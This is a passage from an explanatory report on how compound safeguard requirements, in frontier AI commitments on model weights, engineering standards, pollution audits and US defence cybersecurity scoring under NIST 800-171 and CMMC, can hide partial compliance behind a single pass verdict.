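# Bundled Safeguard Requirements and Hidden Partial Compliance in AI Safety Certification

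## What is a compound safeguard requirement, and what does a pass on one tell the reader?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, put safeguards around those models. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon or a limit on which employees can copy a model. Governments, customers and investors want to know which safeguards a company actually has, and they learn much of this from whether the company passes or fails specific requirements. A requirement is a statement that an organisation must satisfy. Someone gathers evidence, checks whether the organisation satisfies the statement, and reports a pass or a fail.

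Many requirements name several safeguards but receive a single verdict. These are compound requirements, and each separately checkable statement in one is a part. An organisation that meets some parts but not others is in partial compliance. If the published verdict does not reveal this, the partial compliance is hidden, and the reader sees the same "pass" that a fully compliant organisation would get.

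### Requirements, safeguards and the people who check them

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, distinguishes requirements from controls, the auditors' word for safeguards. Requirements come from laws, contracts and internal policies and set out what an organisation must do, while controls are the steps it takes to meet them. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires organisations to assess the risks to electronic patient records, and ISACA matches that duty to three controls in the catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency (NIST has merged one of them into another). A different HIPAA duty matches only one NIST control, yet it covers policies and procedures to prevent, detect, contain and correct security violations. A hospital could be good at prevention and have no plan for correction. Whether a requirement is compound therefore depends on how many parts of its statement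 could be true or false independently, not on how many controls it matches.

The assessor is the person or body that gathers the evidence and gives the verdict. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of checking, uses "declaration" for an organisation's own statement that it meets a requirement, or in plainer words a self-declaration. Certification is the same statement made by a body that is independent of the organisation and has no interest in the product as a user. A consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control still counts as the company, so hiring one does not turn a self-declaration into a certification.

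Detail can be lost between an audit and the decision that follows it. ISO/IEC defines an audit as determining the *extent* to which an organisation fulfils requirements, but the decision is only whether the evidence demonstrates fulfilment. An assessor who knows that an organisation has two of three required safeguards must still choose one of those two outcomes. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has no term for partial fulfilment of a requirement, either in decisions or in the statements based on them.

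Frontier AI has little certification in this strict sense so far, though practice is moving toward it. Most statements about its safeguards are self-declarations or outside reviews, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most of the outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. In September 2026, six large companies signed a White House pledge of independent audits and internal controls, which Duball described as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The problem with a single verdict also arises when a company assesses its own safeguards.

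### One statement, one verdict

Software and systems engineers have long dealt with compound requirements, because a tester has to check every line of a specification. IBM's *Compound requirement*, a help page for a tool that checks specifications, defines one as a requirement with two or more statements that are each verified separately. IBM advises splitting them until every statement has "one actor, one action, and one object". It asks what the status of a compound requirement is when one statement is 70% complete and the other only 30%. An average of 50% describes neither statement, and "incomplete" would be just as accurate if they were 99% and 0% complete.

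The international standard on requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), has much the same rule. It defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. Each requirement should also be "singular". The 2011 edition, as quoted in *Lack of Attention to Singular (or Atomic) Requirements* (Honig, Noda and Takada, 2016), called for one requirement per statement "with no use of conjunctions". *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases the current edition as calling for exactly one capability per requirement, with no conjunctions that bundle several together. Its example is a line about a user's ability to send, receive and delete e-mail and attachments. Three actions on two objects make six capabilities, and an e-mail program could have any five of them without the sixth. *ImReq* also cites a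 survey of 90 requirements engineers in which about 47% did not know the standard.

Honig and colleagues add that banning conjunctions is not enough, and an example on IBM's own page supports this. The faulty version has one clause with a speed limit for a car and another with a limit for a motorbike. IBM's correction has a single verb but still sets 50 km/h for the car and 30 km/h for the motorbike, so the car can comply while the motorbike does not. Under a test that Honig and colleagues take from a consulting blog, a requirement should be split into two or more, whatever its grammar, if someone can say that half of it is implemented.

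For certificates, the most relevant reason for the rule is that it is hard to give a requirement an overall status when one aspect passes and others fail (International Council on Systems Engineering [INCOSE], *Guide to Writing Requirements*, 2023). INCOSE even calls a requirement unverifiable if it is not singular. It notes that some organisations allow an exception for two actions that always go together, such as putting out a lit match and dropping it into a container.

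Engineers disagree about how far to split a compound requirement. Inthongsuk and colleagues list over-splitting as a fault still to fix in their own software, which uses a language model to check requirements. Honig and colleagues may split too little. They count an extended login requirement as atomic, their word for singular, although it covers password checks, encrypted storage, an account lock after three failures and a time limit on the screen. That may be a sensible unit for planning software, but it is a poor one for anyone who relies on a pass, since a system could check passwords correctly and never lock an account. For an assessment, the better test is whether one statement in the requirement can be true while another is false, and whether knowing this would change what a reader does.

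### The 2023 commitment on model weights

In July 2023 seven US companies made voluntary promises to the Biden administration about their AI systems. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight of these promises, and outside researchers have since scored the companies on them. The third promise concerns model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine its behaviour. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so a theft can undo many other safeguards.

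The heading commits companies to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased weights. The text beneath it has three parts:

- The company limits access to the weights to people whose job requires it.
- It establishes a robust programme to detect insider threats (employees or contractors who might steal or leak the weights), consistent with the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets.
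- It stores and works with the weights in an appropriately secure environment.

Any of these can be true without the others. Three parts are enough to show the difficulty, although one could split the last item further under IBM's rule, because a company might store weights securely but let its staff work with them on less secure machines.

A developer might limit access to its model weights and keep them in a secure environment, but have no programme to detect insider threats. An authorised engineer could then copy the weights unnoticed. The developer could still write on its website, "We have invested in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect our model weights." Nearly all of that wording is defensible, since the secure environment is cybersecurity and the access limits are a safeguard against insiders. But the full commitment also includes a detection programme, so claiming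 to meet all of it would be an overstatement. A reader who has only the developer's sentence cannot see that, and in 2023 no auditor was in place to point it out. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

How much a reader can learn from a pass depends on the aggregation rule, which turns findings on the parts into one verdict. Three parts, each present or absent, allow eight combinations. If an assessor gives a pass only when all three are present, and the reader knows this, then the reader knows that no safeguard is missing. If two out of three are enough, a pass fits four combinations, and in three of those a safeguard is missing. The reader cannot tell which safeguard, if any, is missing, though it may matter a great deal. A government worried about spies on the payroll,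 for example, cares most about the detection programme. A reader who does not know the rule learns even less, since the pass fits any combination the assessor was willing to accept.

The strict rule also has a drawback. Although a pass is informative, a fail is nearly useless because it covers the other seven combinations, from no safeguards to all but one.

### Fraud, scope gaps and lapsed safeguards

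Partial compliance can stay hidden even when nobody lies. If a developer told its assessor that it had a detection programme when it had none, that would be fraud, and the remedy would be deeper access to evidence and penalties for deceit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and at the highest an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They consider the top two levels out of reach for now. But even an audit at the highest level could report only "pass" on a compound requirement. The missing safeguard may then be recorded only in the assessor's notes, even if the developer was candid and the assessor careful.

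The distinction between deception and honest misreading is less clear when a company assesses itself. A developer misleads its readers if it claims to meet the whole requirement while knowing that a part is missing. If it sincerely takes "insider threat safeguards" to mean an access list, it is not lying, but its readers are just as poorly informed.

A verdict can also be right on every part but cover a different system from the one the reader cares about. A certificate gives no assurance about anything outside its scope. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which excludes GPT-4 and Claude 2. A developer could apply all three safeguards to a new model, leave an older model's weights on an open server, and still meet its commitments. Splitting the requirement into parts would not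 expose this gap, because every part would pass. The reader would need a list of the systems the assessor examined.

Another failure is lapse, in which a developer stops meeting the requirement after the verdict. Suppose the developer has all three safeguards in March, passes, and disbands its detection team in June. The verdict was correct when the assessor gave it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to state explicit conditions and to stop being valid once those conditions no longer hold. Certification bodies already deal with lapse by repeating their checks, which they call surveillance, and by suspending or withdrawing certificates. In hidden partial compliance, by contrast, a safeguard is already missing from a system inside the scope on the day of the verdict, and repeated checks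 that end in the same single verdict would still not reveal the gap. Real cases may mix these failures, and someone who investigates a theft of weights a year later may find it hard to say which came first.

Compound requirements also resemble defence in depth, the practice of building several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. But whether a requirement is compound depends only on how it is written. Engineers who build three layers can write a separate requirement for each, and a regulator can write a compound requirement about things that are not layers, such as publishing a safety report and training staff. The commitment on weights is a compound requirement about layers, so an assessor who knows that the design can survive the failure of one layer may be tempted to excuse a layer that the developer never built. A reader who is then told that the developer meets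 the commitment will assume that there are three layers when there are only two.

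## How can a requirement with missing parts still come out as a pass?

A requirement that joins several parts with "and" is met only if every part is met. So a developer with no programme to detect insider threats has not met the 2023 commitment on weights, whatever else it has in place. An assessor who knew whether each part was met and applied this rule strictly would never pass a partial implementation.

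Assessors can wrongly pass a requirement because their evidence is limited or because they have some freedom to decide what it demands. More thorough checking would help an assessor who overlooked a gap, but it would not change the verdict of one who saw the gap and decided it did not count.

### Overall impressions and the evidence on offer

The simplest way for an assessor to wrongly pass a requirement is to judge all its parts together on a general impression. A similar problem occurs in surveys with double-barrelled questions, which ask for one answer to two questions. Menold (2020), in *Double Barreled Questions*, ran two randomised experiments comparing such questions with versions that kept only one of the two items, and concluded that respondents may think about one item and disregard the other. The wider evidence on how much harm these questions do is mixed. An assessor with one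 box to tick for two safeguards is in much the same position as a survey respondent, although the assessor is trained.

Tests of AI models as judges give more direct evidence, because the researchers know exactly what is missing. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, took 200 ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts. For each question, the judge saw one complete answer and one that contained only half of the required items. It also had the full reference answer, and had to call each candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang varied the instructions:

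| What the judge did | Half-complete answers recognised as partial |
|---|---|
| Judged the answer as a whole, with completeness on its list of criteria | 46–70% |
| Split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference | 13–56% |
| Split the reference into required items and looked for each in the answer | 75–95% |

The ranges cover four models for the first two methods and three for the last. Every method accepted at least 94% of the complete answers, so the judges' errors were almost entirely on incomplete ones.

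A judge that checks an answer claim by claim looks only at what the answer contains, so it can miss what was left out. This explains the middle row, which is surprising because checking each claim sounds more careful than forming an overall impression. In a smaller test, Zhang explicitly told this judge to consider completeness, and its accuracy did not improve, but a list of the required items helped.

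An auditor does the equivalent of the middle row by checking the documents a company has handed over and finding each in order. Evidence for one part of a requirement can then be mistaken for evidence of the whole. A customer of HITRUST, a US body that certifies security and privacy programmes, wrote in a forum post titled *Each requirement statement should address only one idea* that a single risk assessment may serve as evidence for requirements in four different areas, though for some of them it is not enough on its own. The customer added that many compliance teams measure progress more by the evidence they have produced than by the requirements they have completed. The customer was complaining about duplicated work, not false passes, but a file with a document beside every requirement could look finished when some requirements are only half covered.

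Zhang's results call for some caution, because the judges are older models than today's best and the complete answers were exact copies of the reference, which makes them unusually easy to accept. When other models wrote the answers, the item-by-item judge rejected most of the supposedly complete ones, and some of them probably were incomplete. It can also be unclear what counts as a part. Zhang labelled a small set by hand for factual correctness and accepted nine of the ten half-complete answers. One gave the date on which the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but left out when Congress passed it. The question had asked only about ratification, so the omission arguably didn't matter. An assessor who passes four safeguards out of five may be reasoning the same way, and may sometimes be right.

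Other experiments with AI judges give similar but weaker evidence. *Theoria* (2026) compares a system that checks solutions step by step with a model that judges each solution as a whole and is instructed to abstain unless it is highly confident. Out of 185 problems, the whole-solution judge certified 148 and got 14 wrong (9.5%), while the step-by-step system certified 105 and got 9 wrong (8.6%). The error rates are nearly equal, but the whole-solution judge certified 52 problems that the other system declined, and 10 of those were wrong. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests AI judges on research reports, found that omissions are harder for a judge to notice when it reads the whole report than when it sees the affected passage. The same judges missed some other faults, such as drifting off topic, unless they saw the whole report.

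### Parts that nobody tests

An assessor short of time may test only some parts of a requirement and assume the rest are met. Auditors normally rely on sampling. A few hundred lines of an access log, for instance, are good evidence about the others because the lines are alike. The parts of a compound requirement are usually not alike. For example, a well-kept list of who may open the model weights is weak evidence that anyone is monitoring for leaks.

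Readers of a report cannot always tell how much of the total a sample covers. Under an archived interpretation on the website of the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, auditors who report on a service provider's controls should state whether they tested a sample or every item, but they need not give the total number of items. A sample of 25 records could be nearly all of them or one in a thousand. The payment card industry is more open about untested requirements. Its security standard, PCI DSS, applies to companies that handle card data, and PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v3 ROC Reporting Template* (2014) already had a separate summary for requirements the assessor had marked "Not Tested".

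An assessor can also mistake a written policy for a working safeguard. This mistake is especially easy to make with a compound requirement, because one document can mention every part. A two-page policy on model weights may call for access limits, a detection programme and secure storage. An assessor who accepts it as proof will pass all three, even if the company has built only the first. That assessor lacks operating evidence, which shows that a safeguard works in use over time.

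Accountants have separate kinds of report for design and operation. Many technology companies show their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor gives an opinion on the company's controls over its systems and data, using criteria from the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants. According to the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), a "type 2" report gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. A "type 1" report has neither. A company with a type 1 report can truthfully tell customers that it has a SOC 2 report, and a customer who does not ask which type may believe that someone tested the controls in use. A SOC 3 report gives the auditor's opinion on operation but omits the detailed tests and results, so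 readers have to trust how the auditor combined those results into an overall opinion.

### Parts that the assessor excuses, replaces or never had to check

An assessor can also knowingly pass a requirement with a missing part when the rules allow it. One way is to rule the part not applicable, which is often reasonable. AICPA's example is a criterion on how a company collects personal information, which makes no sense for a company that never collects any directly from the people concerned. But once the assessor removes B, the requirement "A and B and C" becomes "A and C", and a pass on the shorter version looks the same as a pass on the original. Excusing a missing part has a similar effect, and a US defence rule lets assessors record some exceptions as met.

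The assessor may also accept a substitute for the measure the requirement names. A developer with no detection programme might argue that no employee can open the weights without a second person present. That could be as good as detection, or better, but a reader who is planning around a detection programme needs to know about the substitution. The payment card standard calls such substitutes "compensating controls" and allows them. According to PCI SSC's *The New Approach to Reporting*, the assessor's full report flags where a company has relied on one, or on its own "customized approach". Outsiders may not see that report. According to Security Boulevard's *Which Businesses Are Required to Submit a PCI ROC* (2026), banks and customers often receive a short attestation, while the company shares the full report more selectively.

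In other cases, the requirement does not call for a check of each part. It may state a broad outcome, such as protecting weights from theft, and mention individual safeguards only as examples or guidance. The SOC 2 criteria work like this. AICPA & CIMA's *Mapping* (2023) calls them "outcome-based", and the outcomes are objectives that the company's own management sets. Each criterion has several "points of focus", which describe important characteristics of a system that meets it. Linford & Co's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* counts 61 criteria and almost 300 points of focus, or about five for each criterion. AICPA states that assessors need not check whether a company has addressed each point. The availability criteria set no minimum level of performance.

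There is a good case for this flexibility, since some points do not fit some companies and a fixed list can force a company to install measures it doesn't need. A missing point also doesn't make a pass on the outcome false, because the points were never conditions. But the pass can mislead a reader who takes the list of points for a list of confirmed safeguards.

### How much is a pass worth?

A simple model shows how much these routes can weaken a verdict. Suppose a requirement has five parts, each in place with probability 0.9, and the parts are independent, meaning that a gap in one doesn't change the probability of gaps in the others. Before anyone checks, the chance that all five are in place is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

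An assessor now checks two of the five parts without error and passes every organisation that has both. A pass is no evidence about the other three parts, so the probability that all five are in place is 0.9^3, or about 73%. More than a quarter of the passes are therefore false, even though every check was correct. In about nine in ten of these false passes, only one part is missing.

Suppose instead that the assessor checks all five parts but notices each gap only half the time. A part looks fine if it is in place (probability 0.9) or if it is missing and the assessor overlooks the gap (probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). So a part looks fine with probability 0.95, and one that looks fine is in place with probability 0.9/0.95. If all five look fine, the probability that all five are in place is (0.9/0.95)^5, about 76%. In this example, checking all five parts this carelessly gives about as much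 assurance as checking two of them perfectly.

A pass is less reliable when a requirement has more parts. With ten parts, a pass from the assessor who checks two leaves a 43% chance (0.9^8) that all ten are in place, and a pass from the careless assessor leaves a 58% chance. The assessor who checks two parts could make the pass much more useful to readers, without extra work, by publishing which two they were. Readers would then know that those two are in place and that the other eight still need checking.

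Independence is a strong assumption. An organisation with a capable security team will tend to have every part, while one without such a team may lack several. Alternatively, a company may have money for only four safeguards and leave out the most expensive one. The table keeps each part's probability at 0.9 and changes only how the missing parts are distributed across organisations.

| How gaps fall across organisations | All five in place, given a pass: two parts checked perfectly | All five in place, given a pass: all checked, half of gaps noticed |
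|---|---|---|
| Independently | 73% | 76% |
| Mostly in a careless minority | 91% | 92% |
| All five parts present or all five missing | 100% | 99.7% |
| Never more than one gap in an organisation | 62.5% | 67% |

In the second row, 80% of organisations have each part with probability 0.99, and the other 20% have each part with probability 0.54. In the last row, half of the organisations have all five parts and the other half lack exactly one, which is equally likely to be any of the five.

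A few checks work well when gaps cluster, because an organisation with one gap probably has others and the assessor will find one of them. When gaps are spread out, each one is easier to miss. Assessors miss even more if organisations know in advance which two parts will be checked. Suppose half of the organisations lack one part and always choose it from the other three. Every organisation then passes, so the chance that a passing organisation has everything in place is still 50%, the same as before the assessment.

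Correlation among the assessor's own oversights matters less here. If the careless assessor is equally likely to notice every gap in an organisation or none of them, the 76% falls only to 74%. The inputs to all these calculations are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI safeguards. But the calculations show that false passes can be common even when most safeguards are in place and no one is dishonest.

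### What a fail conceals

A perfectly strict and accurate assessor would avoid all of this, but the drawback of the strict rule grows with the number of parts. With five parts, a fail covers 31 of the 2^5 = 32 possible states, from four safeguards down to none. If each part independently has a 0.9 probability of being present, about 41% of organisations would fail. Of the organisations that fail, four in five would lack exactly one part, and about one in 41,000 would lack all five. Information theory measures the lost detail in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In this example, a full list of which parts are present contains about 2.3 bits, and the pass-or-fail verdict contains slightly less than one.

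A strict rule that fails a company for any missing safeguard could make assessors lenient. Someone who has found four good safeguards and one gap may think it unfair to fail the company, and record a pass instead. If so, the rule would cause some of the false passes it is meant to prevent.

The closest evidence comes from juries, who also have to fit a complicated case into a few verdicts. Kaplan and Simon's *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options* describes an experiment by Vidmar in which simulated jurors judged a fictional shooting. When the only choices were "innocent" and "guilty of first degree murder", 54% acquitted, compared with 8% when they could also choose second-degree murder or manslaughter. Bindler and Hjalmarsson's *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (2018) reports similar behaviour by real juries in trials at London's Old Bailey up to 1871. Juries became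 more likely to convict when punishments became milder, both as Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another and when the American Revolution temporarily stopped the transportation of convicts. The effect was large and lasting.

Both studies support the leniency argument but narrow it. In Vidmar's experiment, acquittals rose with the severity of the mildest guilty verdict available. At the Old Bailey, the punishment changed. The pressure to be lenient therefore seems to come more from the consequences of an adverse verdict for the person who receives it than from the number of verdicts. An assessor is more likely to be generous to a developer that would lose a government contract by failing than to one that would only get a list of repairs. Jurors are an imperfect stand-in for assessors, though, because they need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, whereas an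 assessor is supposed to withhold a pass until the evidence supports it.

The obvious remedy is a middle verdict, which the payment card industry briefly had. In March 2022, the new version of its standard let assessors mark a requirement as "In Place with Remediation" to show where an organisation needed to improve. The council that runs the standard withdrew the option later that year. Goodspeed (2022) explains in *Changes to PCI DSS v4.0 Reporting* that assessors would record such areas on a separate worksheet instead. According to usd's *PCI DSS 4.0* (2022), the council's advisers had worried that the option could "falsely give the impression of different qualities of compliance". That view is defensible if every requirement is fully in place by the end of the assessment, but withdrawing the option removed from the main report a distinction that assessors had already made.

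### Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

Assessors can have a much plainer motive for leniency, which is that the company they assess is also their customer. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants over two years. They altered several things at once:

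- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was probably too little to cover the measurements.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
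- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more per audit than the least accurate.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit, while the backchecks found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks did. In the reformed group, that gap was about 80% smaller.

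Average pollution in the reformed group was also 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. But the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so an honest report carried less risk for plants slightly over the limit.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that incentives, not a lack of skill, were at fault. It does not show that changing who pays would be enough, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package and could not separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers also doubt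 that some of the measures would work alone, since a plant that can still choose its auditor can pick a lenient one even if the auditor is paid from a central pool. The regulator seems to have found the results persuasive. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that new guidelines in 2015 required random assignment of auditors.

Auditors in both groups of the experiment reported each pollutant separately, so the results cannot show whether bundling would have made false passes more or less common. They do show that splitting a requirement does not prevent false passes by itself when the auditor depends on the client, because auditors under the old system also reported pollutants separately and invented acceptable numbers for them. Separate readings did make this fraud easier to prove, since the colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and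 compare the two numbers. A single "compliant" for the whole plant would have given them much less to check.

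## How do security audits split a requirement, and how do they add the parts up again?

In the Gujarat experiment, each pollutant had its own reading, so the parts of an audit were clear. A security requirement is written as a sentence, and someone has to decide what its parts are before an assessor can check them. For example, many companies in the supply chain of the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), government information that needs protection although it is not classified, such as some engineering drawings of military equipment. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 sets 110 requirements for protecting CUI, and a companion guide, 800-171A, splits them into 320 smaller statements. A federal regulation has a formula for turning findings on these statements into a score and a status, which leave out most of the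 detail that the splitting adds.

### From 110 requirements to 320 statements

*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Dempsey and Pillitteri, 2018) calls each smaller statement a determination statement. The assessor finds each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". A finding of "other than satisfied" can mean that something looks wrong, or that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. A company that lacks a safeguard therefore gets the same finding as one that has the safeguard but cannot prove it, and only the reasons given in the assessment report distinguish the two cases.

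Requirement 3.1.7 tells companies to prevent non-privileged users from running privileged functions, and to capture the use of those functions in audit logs. A privileged function is an action reserved for administrators, such as creating an account or switching off a security tool. The wording suggests two parts, but the guide has four:

- (a) The company has defined its privileged functions.
- (b) It has defined who its non-privileged users are.
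- (c) It prevents those users from running privileged functions.
- (d) Its audit logs capture the use of privileged functions.

An assessor needs the two definitions to check whether the company blocks every ordinary user from every administrator's action. A company can lack them and still mostly satisfy (c), because common operating systems block ordinary accounts from many such actions by default. A company can also satisfy the first three statements and keep no logs. It would then be well protected against ordinary users but would struggle to investigate a dishonest administrator, who is allowed to run the functions and whose actions only a log would reveal.

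Requirement 3.1.3 reads "Control the flow of CUI in accordance with approved authorizations." It has one verb and no conjunction, so it would pass the grammatical test that software engineers use for singular requirements, but Ross and colleagues split it into five statements. The first four require the company to have defined its policies for controlling the flow, defined the methods and mechanisms for enforcing them, identified the sources and destinations of the information, and defined who or what may send it where. Only the fifth concerns whether the company enforces any of this, so a company that had written all the rules but enforced none of them would satisfy four of the five statements.

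This proportion is extreme, but definitions are common throughout. The 22 requirements on access control produce 70 statements, and a little under half of them are about whether the company has defined or identified something. So the guide separates the demands stated in a requirement and also adds conditions that the requirement at most implies. A small firm whose drawings never leave an approved network still fails the first statement of 3.1.3 if it has never written down a policy. One reasonable defence of this strictness is that an unwritten practice can disappear when the one person who understands it resigns, and that an assessor has nothing to compare the practice with. But it also means that much of the work of complying and checking goes into documents.

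The splitting is also incomplete. One statement under 3.1.14 requires a company to identify and implement the points through which it manages remote access, and one under 3.1.18 requires it to monitor and log mobile device connections. A company could do either half of each without the other. A statement under 3.1.12 is satisfied if the company permits remote sessions, which is hardly a safeguard. A company that forbids them presumably has the statement marked as not applicable. Splitting further would add to the 320 findings, which are already a lot for a small machine shop.

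### Examine, interview, test

Assessors can gather evidence in three ways. They can *examine* something, such as a policy, a configuration setting or a log, by reading or observing it. They can *interview* the people involved. They can also *test* a mechanism or an activity by operating it under specified conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen.

For 3.1.7, Ross and colleagues suggest examining the access control policy, the list of privileged functions and their assigned accounts, and the audit logs. The assessor could interview the people who decide on privileges, or the system's developers, and could test the mechanism that blocks ordinary users and the one that records privileged actions. For example, an assessor might log in with an ordinary account, try to create a new user and see whether the system refuses, then do the same from an administrator's account and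 look for the entry in the log.

Some methods suit certain statements better than others. A document can settle whether the company has defined its privileged functions, but it is much weaker evidence that the system blocks anyone. The guide lists the methods once for each requirement and leaves the choice open, without indicating which method suits which statement. It does not require the assessor to test the blocking mechanism before finding (c) satisfied. An assessor who reads the policy and speaks to one administrator can produce four separate findings from the same two sources. Even after the requirement is split, then, an assessor can still mistake a written policy for a working safeguard.

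Ross and colleagues allow this freedom because their procedures are meant for everything from a company's review of its own systems to a government inspection. They expect whoever orders an assessment to decide how deep it should go and how much it should cover. That is sensible for a general guide, but it means that a finding of "satisfied" can rest on strong or weak evidence. A reader who wants to know whether anyone tested the safeguard has to find out which method the assessor used.

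The defence regulation is stricter in one respect. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a section of the online edition of US federal regulations, requires evidence to be in final form. Drafts, working papers and unapproved policies therefore do not count, though an approved policy is still admissible even if nobody follows it.

### How 320 findings become one number

CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, is the department's programme for checking its suppliers. It has three levels, and Level 2 uses the 110 requirements. A requirement is "met" only if the company satisfies every applicable statement under it, so one unmet statement fails the whole requirement. The score starts at 110 and loses points for each requirement that is not met. The regulation bases the number of points on how much harm the gap could do:

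| Points lost | Number of requirements | Effect of not implementing them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI |
| 3 | 14 | Specific and confined effect on security |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect effect on security |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | Depends on how much the company has implemented |
| No score | 1 | Without an up-to-date system security plan, the assessor cannot complete the assessment |

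A company that meets nothing except the security plan requirement loses 42 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 313 points. Subtracting that from the starting score of 110 gives −203, the lower limit stated in DoD's *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards* (2025).

Both 3.1.7 and 3.1.3 are one-point requirements. Under 3.1.7, a company that does everything except keep the log loses one point, and so does a company that lets every employee act as an administrator (though the second would probably lose more points elsewhere). A company that satisfied all but one statement under each of the 109 scored requirements would satisfy 211 of the 320 statements, or about two-thirds, and score around −200.

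The regulation gives credit for partial implementation in only two cases. The first is multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove who they are in more than one way, for example with a password and a code from a phone. Companies usually introduce it first for remote users and administrators, because those users are few and their accounts matter most. A company that has covered only those two groups loses three points instead of five. According to DoD, a company that covers only its general users loses all five. The second case is encryption. A company that encrypts its data with a product that has not been validated against FIPS, the federal standard, loses three points instead of the five it would lose for not encrypting at all.

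These two exceptions show how partial credit could work elsewhere. In each, the regulation specifies in advance what counts as partly done and how much credit it earns, so the assessor doesn't have to judge what "mostly done" is worth. A requirement that earns partial credit still counts as not met.

The score gives more information than a pass or fail would, but it doesn't show which requirements are unmet. A company with 105 points may have one five-point gap, one three-point gap and two one-point gaps, or five one-point gaps. More than two million different sets of unmet requirements give exactly 105 points, and nearly all of them consist of five one-point requirements. The sum also treats five one-point gaps as equal to one five-point gap. The regulation's descriptions of the three classes only rank the gaps by seriousness, so treating one gap as exactly five times as bad as another requires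 a further assumption.

### Gaps that count as met

Some missing safeguards do not lower the score. A statement that does not apply reasonably counts as met. Two other categories matter more because they cover safeguards that do apply.

eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), which contains the programme's definitions, describes an "enduring exception" as a system or circumstance where full compliance is not feasible. Its examples include medical devices, test equipment and systems that must copy the configuration of equipment already in the field. The company has to describe the exception in its system security plan, along with any measures that reduce the risk, but needs no plan to remove it. The assessor then marks the requirement as met. A related rule covers equipment that can hold CUI but that nobody can fully secure, such as industrial control systems.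 At Level 2, the assessor reviews how the security plan treats this equipment and does not check it against the other requirements.

A "temporary deficiency" is a problem with a feasible fix that is available or in progress. It normally has to arise after the company has implemented the requirement. If the company records the deficiency in an operational plan of action, reviews it and shows progress, the assessor marks the requirement as met. There is no standard limit on how long the deficiency may last. In the regulation's example, a company patches its validated encryption software, and the patched version is no longer the version that passed validation. Without this category, the company would fail the requirement because it installed a security update.

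But the same category can lead to different scores for two companies with the same gap. Suppose company A had working audit logs until a software update broke them, and it is following a proper plan to repair them. Company B never set up the logs but also has a plan. On the day of the assessment, neither company is recording what its administrators do. Company A still counts as having met 3.1.7 and could score 110. Company B has not met it, so it can score at most 109 and has a deadline. There is a case for treating them differently, since only company A has shown that it can run the safeguard, but a customer's data is equally exposed at both companies that week.

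The assessor also counts a requirement as met by a substitute measure if the department's chief information officer has ruled the substitute equally effective and nothing in the environment has changed since. This is better controlled than letting each assessor decide, because someone outside the assessment has to approve the substitute. The security plan covers enduring exceptions and approved substitutes, and the operational plan of action covers temporary deficiencies, so a reader with both documents should be able to find them all. The score alone does not show whether all 110 requirements are in full operation or several have documented gaps.

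### Why 88 points can be better than 105

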